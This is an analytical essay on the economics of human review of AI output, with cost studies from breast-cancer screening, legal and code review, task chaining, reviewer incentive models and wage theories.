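Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, supplied one. They simulated 1,000 women who attend screening every two years from the age of 40 to 74, with prices from Linköping University Hospital. A radiologist there costs €79 an hour and reads 29 examinations in that time, so a reading costs €2.70. The hospital sends the riskiest 30 per cent of images to two readers and the rest to one. Its licence for the AI system costs €1.90 per examination. (The text gives the licence as €1.9 million for the hospital, but the totals only work at €1.90 each.)

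The hospital's radiologists spent a third less time reading. Over the women's lifetimes, with future costs discounted, the cost of human reading fell from €61,729 to €41,027, but the licence cost €20,840, which was €137 more than the saving. Human reading now makes up 66 per cent of the total cost of reading, down from 100 per cent.

Reading is also a small part of the cost of screening. The whole programme, including X-rays and follow-up tests, costs €529,897 per 1,000 women. Human reading accounts for 8 per cent of that, the AI licence for 4 per cent and taking the X-rays for 63 per cent. Lyth and colleagues found an overall saving of €59,320, but all of it came from cheaper cancer treatment, because they assumed, from trial results, that AI-assisted screening finds more cancers and finds them earlier.

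Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, modelled the British programme with very different prices. They put staff costs at £25.11 per reading and the AI licence at £2.02 per examination. A further £3.89, nearly twice the licence price, covers computer systems, governance and the staff time spent introducing and overseeing the AI system. If one person reads each image alongside the AI system, the total is £31.02, and the human reader accounts for 81 per cent of it. This excludes the extra readings when the two disagree.

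The British reading costs around ten times as much as the Swedish one, and pay can't explain the gap. Hill and Roadevin used a radiologist's salary of £113,962 a year, which is about £71 an hour for 1,600 hours of work. At that rate, their £25.11 per reading would pay for 21 minutes, whereas the Swedish radiologists took about 2 minutes. Hill and Roadevin's figure also covers workload and arbitration between readers, so it may include much time spent away from the images. Lyth and colleagues thought a British reading cost about as much as one from an outside company in Sweden, which charges €4.80, or roughly £4.20. With that price in the British model, the human reader would account for only 41 per cent of the reading cost, and the AI system and its upkeep for the rest.

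Hill and Roadevin concluded that dropping both human readers was the most cost-effective choice. Compared with one reader plus AI, it saved a further £128 per woman over her lifetime but lost 0.0001 of a quality-adjusted life year, a measure that combines length of life with health. At the British threshold used in the study, that loss is worth about £2. Cheaper human reading would reduce the saving, but the saving would have to fall a great deal to change the ranking.

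Other costs can outweigh the radiologists' reading time. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) collected 2024 data from all 16 Norwegian breast centres for *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. Radiologists spent an average of 41 seconds on each reading, excluding readings over ten minutes, and half of the readings took 25 seconds or less. Even if each reading is counted as a full minute, reading took only 9 per cent of their working time. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would reduce this to 4.5 per cent.

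Women whose images look suspicious come back for further tests, and each visit takes about an hour of a radiologist's time. The Norwegian centres recalled 3.2 per cent of women. Hovda and colleagues calculated that if AI raised the rate to 5.5 per cent, recalls would take 4.6 more years of radiologists' work each year, while replacing one reader would save only 3.3 years. Recalls are also expensive at the Swedish prices, with one costing €371, as much as 137 readings.

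MASAI found no increase in false alarms, so an increase is a possibility rather than a forecast, but it could determine whether removing people saves money. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* found that AI reading alone missed fewer cancers than two radiologists did, but raised total costs by 1.35 million Singapore dollars and produced many more false alarms. Radiologists assisted by AI did better on cost, whereas the British model gave the opposite result.

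### Reports and translations

In May 2026 Tate and Yang, two researchers in Wellington, claimed in *Like drinking from a firehose* that generative AI has raised review's share of the work on documents such as reports and proposals from about 20 per cent to more than 80. The person who created a draft used to do most of the work, they wrote, but now does less than 20 per cent.

The claim appeared in an opinion article that drew on an industry panel discussion for business students. Tate and Yang gave no data or method for the percentages, which refer to time and effort, not money. In their example, a person can produce a plausible 50-page report with AI in 15 to 30 minutes, and a reviewer then needs hours to correct it. If the draft takes 30 minutes and the review two hours, review takes 80 per cent of the total time, which fits their percentages.

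However, the Wellington figure includes correcting and rewriting in the reviewer's work. GDPval counts these separately from checking. With one attempt by GPT-5, an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing and an average of 246 minutes redoing failed work. Checking is therefore 31 per cent of the expert's time and redoing is the rest, leaving aside any time spent writing instructions. The Wellington figure is plausible for all the work after the first draft, but it would be too high for checking alone on GDPval's tasks.

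A rise in review's share of the work from 20 to 80 per cent doesn't have to mean more work for reviewers. Suppose a report used to take 8 hours to write and 2 hours to review. If AI cuts the writing to half an hour and review time stays the same, review goes from 20 to 80 per cent of the work. Tate and Yang believe that reviewers' hours have risen too, because people without expertise now send them more drafts with more errors. The percentages can't settle this, because they don't measure the number of drafts or their quality.

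Machine translation with human correction is a simpler case, since both steps have a price per word. Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine translates a thousand words for 10 cents and an agency pays a translator $40 to correct them. Correction then makes up 99.8 per cent of the cost. If the machine cost ten times as much and correction a quarter as much, correction would still make up 91 per cent. The share is high under almost any plausible prices, so it is of little use to an agency. Comparing the $40 with the price of a fresh translation is more useful. If a fresh translation costs $80, using the machine cuts the bill by about half.

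### The European estimate of oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated the cost of the planned rules for the European Commission. The figure that drew attention, for example in DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*, put compliance at 17 per cent of the cost of investing in AI. That figure covers compliance as a whole and does not estimate the cost of human oversight alone.

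Before anyone had to comply, the Commission's proposal for the Act forecast that the time users spend on oversight would cost them roughly €5,000 to €8,000 a year. At an assumed €40 an hour, €8,000 pays for 200 hours, or 4,000 checks of 3 minutes each. An insurer with a million claims could afford to check one in 250, while an employer who uses AI to rank 500 applicants a year could spend 24 minutes on each.

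To turn the range into a share of cost, we would need to know how many decisions the system makes and what it costs to run.

### Where review dominates and where it does not

The cases with enough data for a share of cost compare as follows:

| Case | Costs included | Review's share | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks with GPT-5, one attempt | Model, review, redoing | 28% | Redoing failed work |
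| Professional tasks with GPT-5, repeated attempts | Model, review | 99% | Review |
| Legal documents, before AI review | Collection, processing, review | 73% | Review |
| Swedish breast screening, reading | Human reading, AI licence | 66% | Human reading |
| Swedish breast screening, whole programme | Reading, licence, X-rays, follow-up | 8% | Taking the X-rays |
| British breast screening, one reader plus AI | Human reading, licence, systems and oversight | 81% | Human reading |

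Review makes up most of the cost when each check takes a long time and the software costs little to run. In an extreme case, an expert spends almost two hours checking a result that cost 76 cents. When the software often fails, correcting its work costs more than reviewing it, and review becomes the larger cost only as the software improves. This is why review's share can be 28 per cent or 99 per cent on the same set of professional tasks.

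A radiologist's reading takes a minute or two, so the price of the software matters much more. If the Swedish radiologists read 60 images an hour instead of 29, a reading would cost €1.32, and the radiologists would cost slightly less per examination than the €1.90 software licence. Adding the cost of connecting and overseeing the system, as the British model does, would further lower the radiologists' share of the total cost.

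The licence also gives reason to doubt the premise that the machine's part keeps getting cheaper. The Swedish hospital avoids 0.7 of a reading per examination, worth about €1.90, almost exactly what it pays for the licence. This may be a coincidence, and one hospital's contract can't show how suppliers set prices in general. But a supplier with few competitors has reason to charge close to the value of the labour its product replaces. If suppliers do so, c would follow radiologists' pay more closely than the falling price of computing, and review's share could stay where it is for years.

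None of the shares in the table includes the cost of mistakes that the reviewer misses. Patwardhan and colleagues noted this gap for catastrophic errors, which can be very expensive in some fields. Lijo gives a way to judge when missed errors matter. If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it saves 1,800 minutes per hundred tasks and is worthwhile only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

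These studies don't give a general figure for review's share of the cost of AI decisions, and averaging them would not produce one. For the same radiologists reading the same images, the Swedish share is 66 per cent if the cost of the X-ray machine is left out and 8 per cent if it is included.

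## Whether reviewers can work faster

The argument that the cost disease threatens human review assumes that a check will take as long next year as it does today. But a reviewer looking for errors spends part of the time finding the right page in a file and the rest judging what it says, and software can help a great deal with finding the page. An organisation can also lower r, the share of decisions that people check, if it knows which decisions are likely to be wrong.

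### How long a careful check takes

Lijo models checking as a search. If a decision contains an error, a reviewer needs k minutes on average to find it, and the chance of finding it within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/k). Each extra minute finds less than the one before. Let q be the share of decisions that are wrong, R the minutes it takes to repair an error the reviewer finds, and D the minutes someone loses later to an error the reviewer misses. A reviewer who knows q and wants to lose as little time as possible overall should check for

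t = k × ln(q / q*), where q* = k / (D − R)

At that point, another minute of checking would save one minute of expected trouble. If q is below q*, any checking takes more time than it is expected to save.

In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, R is 10 and D is 600, so q* is about 0.85 per cent. The best check takes about 12 minutes if the AI system gets 10 per cent of decisions wrong, and less than a minute if it gets 1 per cent wrong. Review time can therefore fall just because the AI system improves. But the reviewer uses the improvement to go faster, so about 0.85 per cent of decisions go out with an error in both cases.

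Making errors easier to find shortens reviews and lets fewer errors through. If k falls to 2.5 minutes, the reviewer of the weaker system needs about 8 minutes instead of 12, and errors get through in only 0.42 per cent of decisions. The exact figures depend on the search formula, and Lijo found that they change under other assumptions about how quickly people spot errors.

A reviewer can also save time by trusting the system too much. If the reviewer of the weaker system believes its error rate is a tenth of what it is, each decision takes about 12 minutes less. But after counting the time spent dealing with the errors that get through, the net loss is about 33 minutes per decision.

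### Helping reviewers find the evidence

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tests a way of lowering k on cases from a Los Angeles court. When someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, the company claiming the money can ask for judgment by default. Court staff check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements in about four minutes. The researchers built a tool that reads the file, recommends whether the case meets each of seven requirements and highlights the passages behind each recommendation. They randomly assigned some of 66 law students to use the tool, trained all 66 for 80 minutes and had each review 12 real cases, with at most ten minutes per case.

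Students with the tool spent 25.9 per cent less time on each requirement, about 37 seconds instead of 49. They were also right in roughly 94 per cent of judgments instead of 88. The tool saved 30 per cent or more of the time on requirements that made students comb through many pages for a date or an amount. Tracing who had owned the debt takes more reasoning, and the tool saved 18 per cent of the time on it, which could be due to chance. Students caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

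The catch rates that Worledge and colleagues report for each requirement imply that students caught 67 of 89 defects without the tool and 75 with it. They caught about 3.4 defects per hour of review without the tool and 5.2 with it, a rise of about half. Six of the eight extra catches concern one requirement, whether the request matches the original complaint, so the evidence for the gain in speed is stronger than the evidence for the gain in catches. The students were new to the work and had a checklist, so experienced court staff might benefit more or less from the tool.

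*FactReview* (2026) reports much larger gains in checking scientific papers. Ten graduate students looked for problems in 36 papers. For each paper, one student worked alone, another used OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and another used FactReview, a tool that traces a paper's claims to evidence and reruns its code where it can. The results per paper were:

| Condition | Time | Problems found | Problems found per hour |
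|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 95.6 minutes | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| With Codex | 33.7 minutes | 7.1 | 12.6 |
| With FactReview | 24.8 minutes | 9.4 | 22.7 |

FactReview's developers ran this test themselves. They counted problems against a reference list that may have favoured FactReview, because it began with claims the software had extracted, although people then corrected the list and added to it. The reported times also exclude the time the software took to write its report, but the model's work cost $3.20 per paper, which is little compared with the cost of an hour of a reviewer's time.

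A tool called DeputyDev comments on proposed code changes before an engineer reviews them. *DeputyDev* (2025) describes a controlled experiment with more than 200 engineers. According to *Intuition to Evidence* (2025), the tool cut the average review time by 23 per cent and the time per line of code by 40 per cent. These times don't show whether the engineers found as many faults as before.

### Shorter reviews and more productive ones

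To see why that matters, suppose the insurer's AI system decides 2 per cent of its one million claims wrongly, which makes 20,000 errors a year. Reviewers who spend 3 minutes on each claim catch 80 per cent of them. The insurer could cut the hours in several ways, and the table compares three of them with full review, using invented figures:

| Way of reviewing | Hours | Errors caught | Errors missed | Caught per hour |
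|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim, 3 minutes | 50,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 0.32 |
| Every claim, 1.5 minutes, same method | 25,000 | 11,100 | 8,900 | 0.44 |
| Every claim, 1.5 minutes, better evidence | 25,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 0.64 |
| One claim in ten, 6 minutes | 10,000 | 12,600 | 7,400 | 1.26 |

In the second row, reviewers have half the time, and the catch rate follows Lijo's search formula. They still find the obvious errors, so they catch more errors per hour although nobody has become better at the job. Errors caught per hour is a fair measure of productivity only when the two kinds of review being compared catch the same share of errors. In the third row, better evidence lets reviewers catch the same share in half the time, so their productivity has doubled.

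The Los Angeles court's reviews were very short. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 requests for judgment and found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The court had not rejected any of the 92 for failing the requirements the researchers studied.

In the last row, a second AI system reads every claim and passes the tenth it rates most doubtful to reviewers, who spend 6 minutes on each. That tenth contains 70 per cent of the errors, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of those. They catch almost four times as many errors per hour as before, but the insurer misses 3,400 more errors a year, largely in claims that no one opens. The insurer saves $1.6 million in reviewers' time. Ignoring the cost of the second system, the change therefore saves money only if each additional missed error costs less than about $470. For the shorter review in the second row, the limit is about $200.

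Sending each case to either a person or a machine may also avoid a weakness of joint work. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the summary of a working paper by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues on radiologists. The radiologists gave an AI system's information too little weight relative to their own and ignored the overlap between the two. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists stop making these mistakes, cases should go to either the AI system or a radiologist, but rarely to both. The law students in Los Angeles did better with help than without, so this conclusion may not apply to tasks where the reviewer can quickly confirm the AI system's evidence.

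### One check for ten steps

Many jobs that organisations give to AI have several steps, and a person can check each step or only the final result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models this choice. In the model, a person can do a step by hand or check the AI system's work on it, or the firm can let the AI's output go unchecked into the next AI step. A chain is the paper's term for a series of AI steps with one human check at the end. In one example, an AI system finds data, analyses it and drafts a report, and a data scientist reads only the report.

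Suppose a person needs t minutes to instruct the AI system and check its result on one step, and the system succeeds with probability p. Since a failure means another attempt, the step takes t / p minutes on average. In a chain, the person spends time only on the last step, but every step has to succeed, so the average time is

t / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

Take a job with ten steps that each need 3 minutes per attempt, and let the AI system be equally good at all of them. The person then spends this many minutes on the job:

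| AI's success rate per step | Ten separate checks | Two chains of five steps | One check at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| 95% | 32 | 8 | 5 |
| 80% | 38 | 18 | 28 |
| 70% | 43 | 36 | 106 |

If an AI has a 95 per cent chance of completing each step correctly, all ten steps succeed in only 60 per cent of attempts. Even so, checking once at the end takes a person 84 per cent less time than checking every step. When the success rate for each step is below about 77 per cent, the repeated attempts make a single final check slower than ten separate checks. Two chains of five steps, each checked at the end, are quicker than one chain of ten until the success rate reaches about 87 per cent. Above that rate, one chain is quicker, and one final check replaces two. Demirer and colleagues conclude that small improvements in AI may change little for a while and then lead a firm to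 reorganise the work all at once.

These figures assume that checking the final result takes no longer than checking a single step. In practice it may take longer, but if each step is 95 per cent accurate, the final check could take much longer, almost 19 minutes, before ten separate checks were quicker.

They also assume that the reviewer always recognises a failed result. If the reviewer overlooked one faulty result in five, at a 95 per cent success rate per step, about 10 per cent of jobs would still contain an error after ten checks, and 12 per cent after one check at the end. But a report based on the wrong data can look like a good one. If the reviewer overlooked half of the faulty reports, 25 per cent of the accepted ones would contain an error.

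Demirer and colleagues compared the model's predictions with records of the work people give to AI. They found that the steps done by AI tend to be next to each other, and that people are more likely to leave a step to AI if they also leave the adjacent steps to it. They relied on an AI model to put each occupation's steps in order, and they studied who does the steps, not how long the checks take.

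### What makes reviews longer

AI can also give reviewers more to read. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a company's randomised trial in autumn 2024, in which an AI system suggested fixes in response to code reviewers' comments. Reviewers who could see the suggestions spent 5.5 per cent longer on each change, because they felt responsible for checking the AI system's fix as well as the author's code. The extra time disappeared when the company collapsed the fixes for reviewers and showed them in full only to authors.

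Automated comments can have a similar effect. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) cites an earlier study in which developers resolved 73.8 per cent of such comments but took longer to close each change. A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) said that too many false alarms lead people to ignore the feedback and miss real problems.

The work may also get harder to check. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said that colleagues who write with AI submit larger changes with more quality problems and take too little responsibility for them.

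*From Code Review to Code Critique* also discusses "intent debt", which builds up when no one writes down what a piece of software is meant to achieve. A reviewer can usually ask a colleague why their code works the way it does. If an AI system wrote the code, the colleague who submitted it may not know, and the reviewer has to work out the reason.

Reviewers also lose time between checks. *DeputyDev* cites research from the University of California, Irvine, which suggests that an interruption can lead to an average of 23 minutes of lost focus. An engineer who stops other work for a single 10-minute review would then lose 33 minutes. An engineer who did six reviews in a row would lose 83 minutes, or about 14 per review. The insurer's reviewers, who check claims all day, lose little time this way.

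### Paying for attention

As AI systems make fewer errors, catching each one costs more. When the insurer's system makes 20,000 errors a year, full review costs $125 for each error caught. If the system makes only 2,000 and the reviewers work as before, the cost rises to $1,250. But they may not work as before, because most of their effort would seem pointless.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two professors at the Wharton School, call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. They derived it from a theoretical model and did not time reviewers at work. According to Wharton's summary, the more reliable the AI system, the more a firm has to pay people to keep checking it carefully. A firm might therefore sensibly delay adopting a better system, or rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures. It might even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. The economist Susan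 Athey makes a related point in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI*.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. For example, suppose a careful check takes the insurer's reviewer 10 cents' worth more effort than waving the claim through, and catches 80 per cent of errors. The insurer can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus for every claim that turns out to have been decided correctly. If the AI system is wrong on 2 per cent of claims, care raises the chance of a correct decision by only 1.6 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $6.25 to make care worthwhile. If the system is wrong on 0.2 per cent, the bonus must be at least $62.50. The insurer pays it on nearly every claim, because nearly all are decided correctly anyway.

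Yin and colleagues show that this kind of bonus has to grow in inverse proportion to the AI system's error rate. More elaborate schemes may cost less, but if they depend only on whether finished work is right, their cost still grows without limit as the error rate falls. Their solution is to plant errors. Suppose the insurer gives the reviewer a wrong answer on 2 per cent of claims and pays $6.25 for each one the reviewer corrects. That costs an average of 10 cents per claim, plus about 4 cents for the time spent on the planted claims, however reliable the AI system becomes. The scheme works only if reviewers can't tell the planted errors from real ones.

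An insurer that records the AI system's original answers could also pay reviewers for each confirmed correction. The proof does not cover this arrangement. At an error rate of 0.2 per cent, $62.50 per correction would again average 10 cents a claim. However, a reviewer who checks 160 claims a day would see a real error only about once every three days.

These models assume that reviewers care only about money and effort. The law students in Los Angeles received a $100 gift card and a free dinner whatever they found, and they still caught most of the AI tool's mistakes. But they worked for only four hours, and the tool was wrong often enough to keep them interested.

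Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, reach a related conclusion without assuming that errors become rarer. They assume that AI makes passable work much easier and careful work only a little easier, and that a firm can reward good results but can't fine workers for bad ones. The lowest pay that makes careful work worthwhile is then the extra effort it takes, divided by the chance that careless work fails.

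Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer values the effort of a careful hour at $20 and a careless hour at $10, and that careful work always turns out fine while careless work does so 60 per cent of the time. To make careful review worthwhile, the firm has to pay $10 / 0.4 = $25 for a good result. If AI assistance lowers the two effort figures to $18 and $5, the firm has to pay $13 / 0.4 = $32.50, because the effort a reviewer saves by being careless has grown from $10 to $13.

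If a good result is worth $50 to the firm, careful review used to leave it $25 and now leaves $17.50. Suppose the reviewer could earn $3 an hour above the cost of effort elsewhere. The firm then pays $8 for careless review, because that leaves it an average of $22. Its profit has fallen from $25 to $22, and the reviewer's gain from $5 to $3. Fahn and colleagues think a firm can end up in this position because it can't easily stop its workers from using chatbots. Careful work is more likely to survive when workers have good alternatives, since the firm then has to pay them well anyway.

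Their assumption about effort is based on studies of tasks such as writing and customer support, and review may differ from those tasks. The tool in Los Angeles made careful checking take less effort by showing students where to look.

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models people who learn from an AI system's failures and forget when they rely on the system. If they learn from a failure ten times as fast as they forget, then to keep their skill they have to work on half of all cases themselves when the system fails 10 per cent of the time, and on 91 per cent when it fails 1 per cent of the time. Few firms would pay for that much practice. The effect disappears if reviewers learn as much from checking a correct answer as from diagnosing a failure.

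### When stagnant services sped up

Baumol had counted most services as stagnant, but Bosworth and Triplett (2003), in *Productivity Measurement Issues in Services Industries*, announced that his disease had been cured. Output per hour in the United States grew by 1.3 per cent a year from 1973 to 1995 and twice as fast after that, and services sped up too. In a later account, Triplett and Bosworth wrote that productivity growth had risen in 15 of 22 service industries, and that services were now improving as fast as the whole economy.

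They attributed most of the acceleration to multifactor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and equipment don't explain. In services it had risen from almost nothing to 1.4 per cent a year. Investment in computers also contributed, but less. This fits a pattern in which firms gain from new technology mainly when they reorganise the work around it, for example by replacing ten checks with one.

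The boom continued for a while. Bosworth and Triplett (2007), in *Is the 21st Century Productivity Expansion Still in Services?*, estimated that output per hour across the economy had grown by more than 3 per cent a year since 2000. Growth slowed markedly later that decade. Services as a group had caught up, but Nordhaus's price data, which include the first years of the boom, suggest that the mechanism Baumol described continued to affect the industries that had not.

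A tool that shortened the insurer's reviews by 26 per cent, as in Los Angeles, would save about $520,000 a year. With the machine at 2 cents a claim, however, review's share of cost would only fall from 99.0 to 98.7 per cent. If the machine's cost fell by 40 per cent a year, the cost of review would have to fall just as fast to keep its share from rising. With pay unchanged, that would take about 17 successive cuts of 26 per cent in review time over ten years.

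## Whether reviewers' pay follows the wider economy

The argument's third premise is that w, the hourly cost of a reviewer, rises with pay in the wider economy. For that to happen, employers in the fast-growing parts of the economy have to share their productivity gains with their workers, and reviewers have to be able to leave for those jobs, as Baumol's cellist could leave for the factory.

Gains in output per hour don't always raise pay. Average pay per hour equals output per hour multiplied by labour's share of income, the part that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. Suppose, with invented figures, that output per hour grows by 2 per cent a year for ten years while labour's share falls from 60 to 50 per cent. Output per hour rises by 22 per cent, but average pay rises by less than 2 per cent. If reviewers' pay rises at the same rate as average pay, an hour of a reviewer's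 time would cost the insurer $40.63 and a check would cost $2.03. If pay had kept up with output, they would cost $48.76 and $2.44.

Reviewers' pay can also diverge from everyone else's. People who can check an AI system's work may become so scarce that their pay rises faster, or AI may compete with them and hold their pay down. The insurer's yearly bill depends heavily on which of these happens, but review's share of the bill changes little. If the machine costs 2 cents a claim, review makes up 99 per cent of the bill at $40 an hour and would still make up 95 per cent at $8 an hour.

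### When experts are scarce

The fullest case for fast-rising pay comes from Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. In their model AI systems can do more and more tasks, but the work adds to useful output only if people can afford to check it. Each task has two costs:

- cost to automate: c_A = H / (K × (A + P))
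- cost to verify: c_H = w(S) × t_fb / S

H measures how much information the task requires, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is a firm's private data. More computing power or data makes automation cheaper, and doubling K halves c_A. In the cost to verify, S is the reviewer's experience, w(S) is the hourly pay of someone with that experience, and t_fb is the time it takes to learn whether the result is right. That can be milliseconds for an error in a program and years for an investment in a new company. S shortens the wait because an experienced reviewer can foresee how things will turn out.

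A firm automates a task when c_A is below the pay of the person who would otherwise do it. It can afford to check the result when c_H is below its verification budget B, the most it will pay for safety on that task. This gives four zones:

| | Checking costs less than B | Checking costs more than B |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | Safe industrial zone: AI does the task and people check it | Runaway risk zone: AI does the task and nobody checks it |
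| A person is cheaper than AI | Human artisan zone: people do the task and others can check it | Pure tacit zone: people do the task and checking is unaffordable |

Cheaper computing moves tasks from the bottom row to the top. If c_H doesn't also fall, some of those tasks end up in the runaway risk zone.

Catalini and colleagues add that c_H may rise because of what they call "verification cost disease". They suppose that pay grows faster than experience, with w(S) = w₀ × S^ζ and ζ above 1. The cost to verify is then w₀ × t_fb × S^(ζ − 1), which rises with S, so each check by a more experienced reviewer costs more even though the reviewer is faster.

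In the insurer's case, t_fb / S can stand for the working time of one check. A reviewer at $40 an hour who takes 3 minutes costs $2.00 per claim. A reviewer who is twice as fast costs $1.50 per claim at $60 an hour, $2.00 at $80 and $2.50 at $100. If the insurer's budget is $2.25 per claim, it can afford any of these reviewers except the one paid $100 an hour. Claims that only that reviewer can judge would go out unchecked.

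For all other claims the insurer would hire the $40 reviewer. If two ordinary reviewers could replace one expert, no firm would pay the expert more than twice as much. So the cost disease can occur only if experts can do something that slower reviewers can't do at all, such as spotting a kind of fraud that others miss. The formula has no term for missed errors, so this part of the argument has to come from outside it.

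The formula also departs from ordinary accounting because t_fb measures the time until the outcome is known, not working time. If a customer's complaint reveals a wrong claim decision after 90 days, t_fb is 2,160 hours, or $86,400 at $40 an hour, before dividing by S. Insurers don't pay reviewers for waiting, but Catalini and colleagues count the whole period because the expert remains responsible for the outcome until it is known. That suits a partner in an investment firm, whose money and reputation depend on the result for years, but a claims reviewer usually bears little of the loss from any one claim.

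They attribute the scarcity to AI taking over the routine work on which beginners learn. In the simplified version of the model, a profession's experience settles at the time people spend on routine work and simulated practice combined, divided by the rate at which experience fades. If routine work took 40 per cent of people's time and practice 10 per cent, and AI cut routine work to 15 per cent, experience would eventually halve. If pay stayed the same, each check would then cost twice as much.

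The two parts of the argument conflict, however. When pay rises faster than experience, a loss of experience makes a check cheaper. In the insurer's example, going from the $100 expert back to the $40 reviewer lowers the cost of a claim from $2.50 to $2.00. The pay formula describes how pay differs between a novice and an expert at one moment. A model would need to include supply and demand for reviewers to show that experts' pay will rise as they become scarce, but Catalini and colleagues take wages as given. Their paper is theoretical and has no data on what reviewers earn.

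It also departs from Baumol's argument in how it combines human checking with machine work. The formula, known as Cobb-Douglas, sets the elasticity of substitution σ between them at 1, so the share of income that goes to each never changes. The table shows what happens when machine work grows 100-fold and the amount of checking stays the same, with equal weights on the two:

| Elasticity (σ) | Output | Value of an hour of checking | Share of income going to checking |
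|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times as high | 10 times as high | 50% before and after |
| 0.5 | 2 times as high | 3.9 times as high | rises from 50% to 99% |

At an elasticity of 1, reviewers could become very well paid without review ever dominating costs. At 0.5, review dominates costs, but the value of an hour of review can never rise more than fourfold, because output stalls when there is too little checking. The model therefore supports the idea that reviewers' pay could rise greatly, but contradicts the idea that their share of spending must grow. Catalini and colleagues chose the formula because it is easy to work with, and they note that other forms would allow different degrees of complementarity.

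### Pay for the tasks that remain

Reviewers' pay could also rise because checking is the last part of a job that a machine can't do. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, so if one task goes badly, the product loses most of its value. The title refers to Michael Kremer's 1993 theory of production, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

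In Imas's model, from *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among n tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. If a firm rents a machine that does one of the tasks at a fixed quality, the worker has more time for the others and does them better.

Take a worker with 8 hours and four equally important tasks, and set the quality of each at 1 when it gets 2 hours. Output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. As machines take over tasks, output changes as follows, leaving aside what the machines cost:

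| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Output if the machine is as good as the worker was | Machine quality needed to keep output at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | – |
| One | 2.7 | 2.4 | 0.42 |
| Two | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Three | 8 | 4 | 0.63 |

A machine that did three of the four tasks only two-thirds as well as the worker would still raise output slightly. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism, and conclude that partial automation can raise labour income by making the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable.

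The assumption that quality grows in proportion to time is doubtful for reviewers. The insurer's reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors in 3 minutes. By Lijo's search formula they would catch 99.8 per cent in 12 minutes, so four times as much time improves the result by only a quarter. If the last task in the table followed the same pattern, the machine would have to reach 93 per cent of the worker's quality on the other three before output rose at all. Most of the gain in the model comes from assuming that quality keeps rising in proportion to time.

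The firm must also let reviewers spend the time they save on harder cases. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a radiologist who no longer has to sort routine images and spends more time on difficult diagnoses. An insurer whose reviewers save an hour may instead give them another 20 claims, or employ fewer reviewers.

Even if a worker becomes more valuable to the firm, pay rises only if the firm can't easily find someone else. Gans cites the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who distinguish two cases. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder and fewer people can do it, so pay can rise while employment falls. If software takes over the most demanding part of a job, more people qualify for the rest, so pay can fall while employment rises.

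AI can raise or lower the skill that review requires. A reviewer who sees only the cases an AI system flags as uncertain has harder work and needs more skill. But in the Los Angeles trial, briefly trained law students worked accurately with a tool that highlighted the evidence, and a court using such a tool could recruit from a much larger pool. Althoff and Reichardt call this effect simplification. In their model of the labour market, AI raises average wages by 21 per cent and, by making tasks simpler, lets workers of all skill levels compete for the same jobs. If review followed that pattern, pay in general would rise while the premium for trained reviewers shrank.

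The number of tasks in a job also affects how much a firm gains by automating one of them. Imas compares a job with one task left for people to a job with twenty. If automating a task costs $10 million in either case, the investment saves a whole salary for each worker in the first job and only part of one in the second. So firms should try hardest to automate jobs with one or two tasks, such as checking claims all day. The difference is smaller in a large department, where small savings of time add up to whole jobs. The insurer's 50,000 hours a year occupy about 31 full-time reviewers, and software that saved each of them a tenth of their time would let it employ three fewer.

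Because of this, a reviewer's pay may rise for years and then drop. While only a person can do the check, each improvement in the AI system makes the check more valuable. Once a machine can plausibly do it too, the firm has an alternative, and Gans says the effect on wages becomes harder to predict.

### When a machine could do the review

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where pay ends up if AI can do any kind of work, given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. A worker's pay then equals the value of the computing power that a firm saves by employing a person.

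Suppose software could check an insurance claim as well as a person does for 50 cents' worth of computing. A reviewer who checks 20 claims an hour would save the insurer $10 of computing, so the insurer would have no reason to pay more than $10 an hour, whatever people earn elsewhere. If better software halved the computing needed, that limit would fall to $5.

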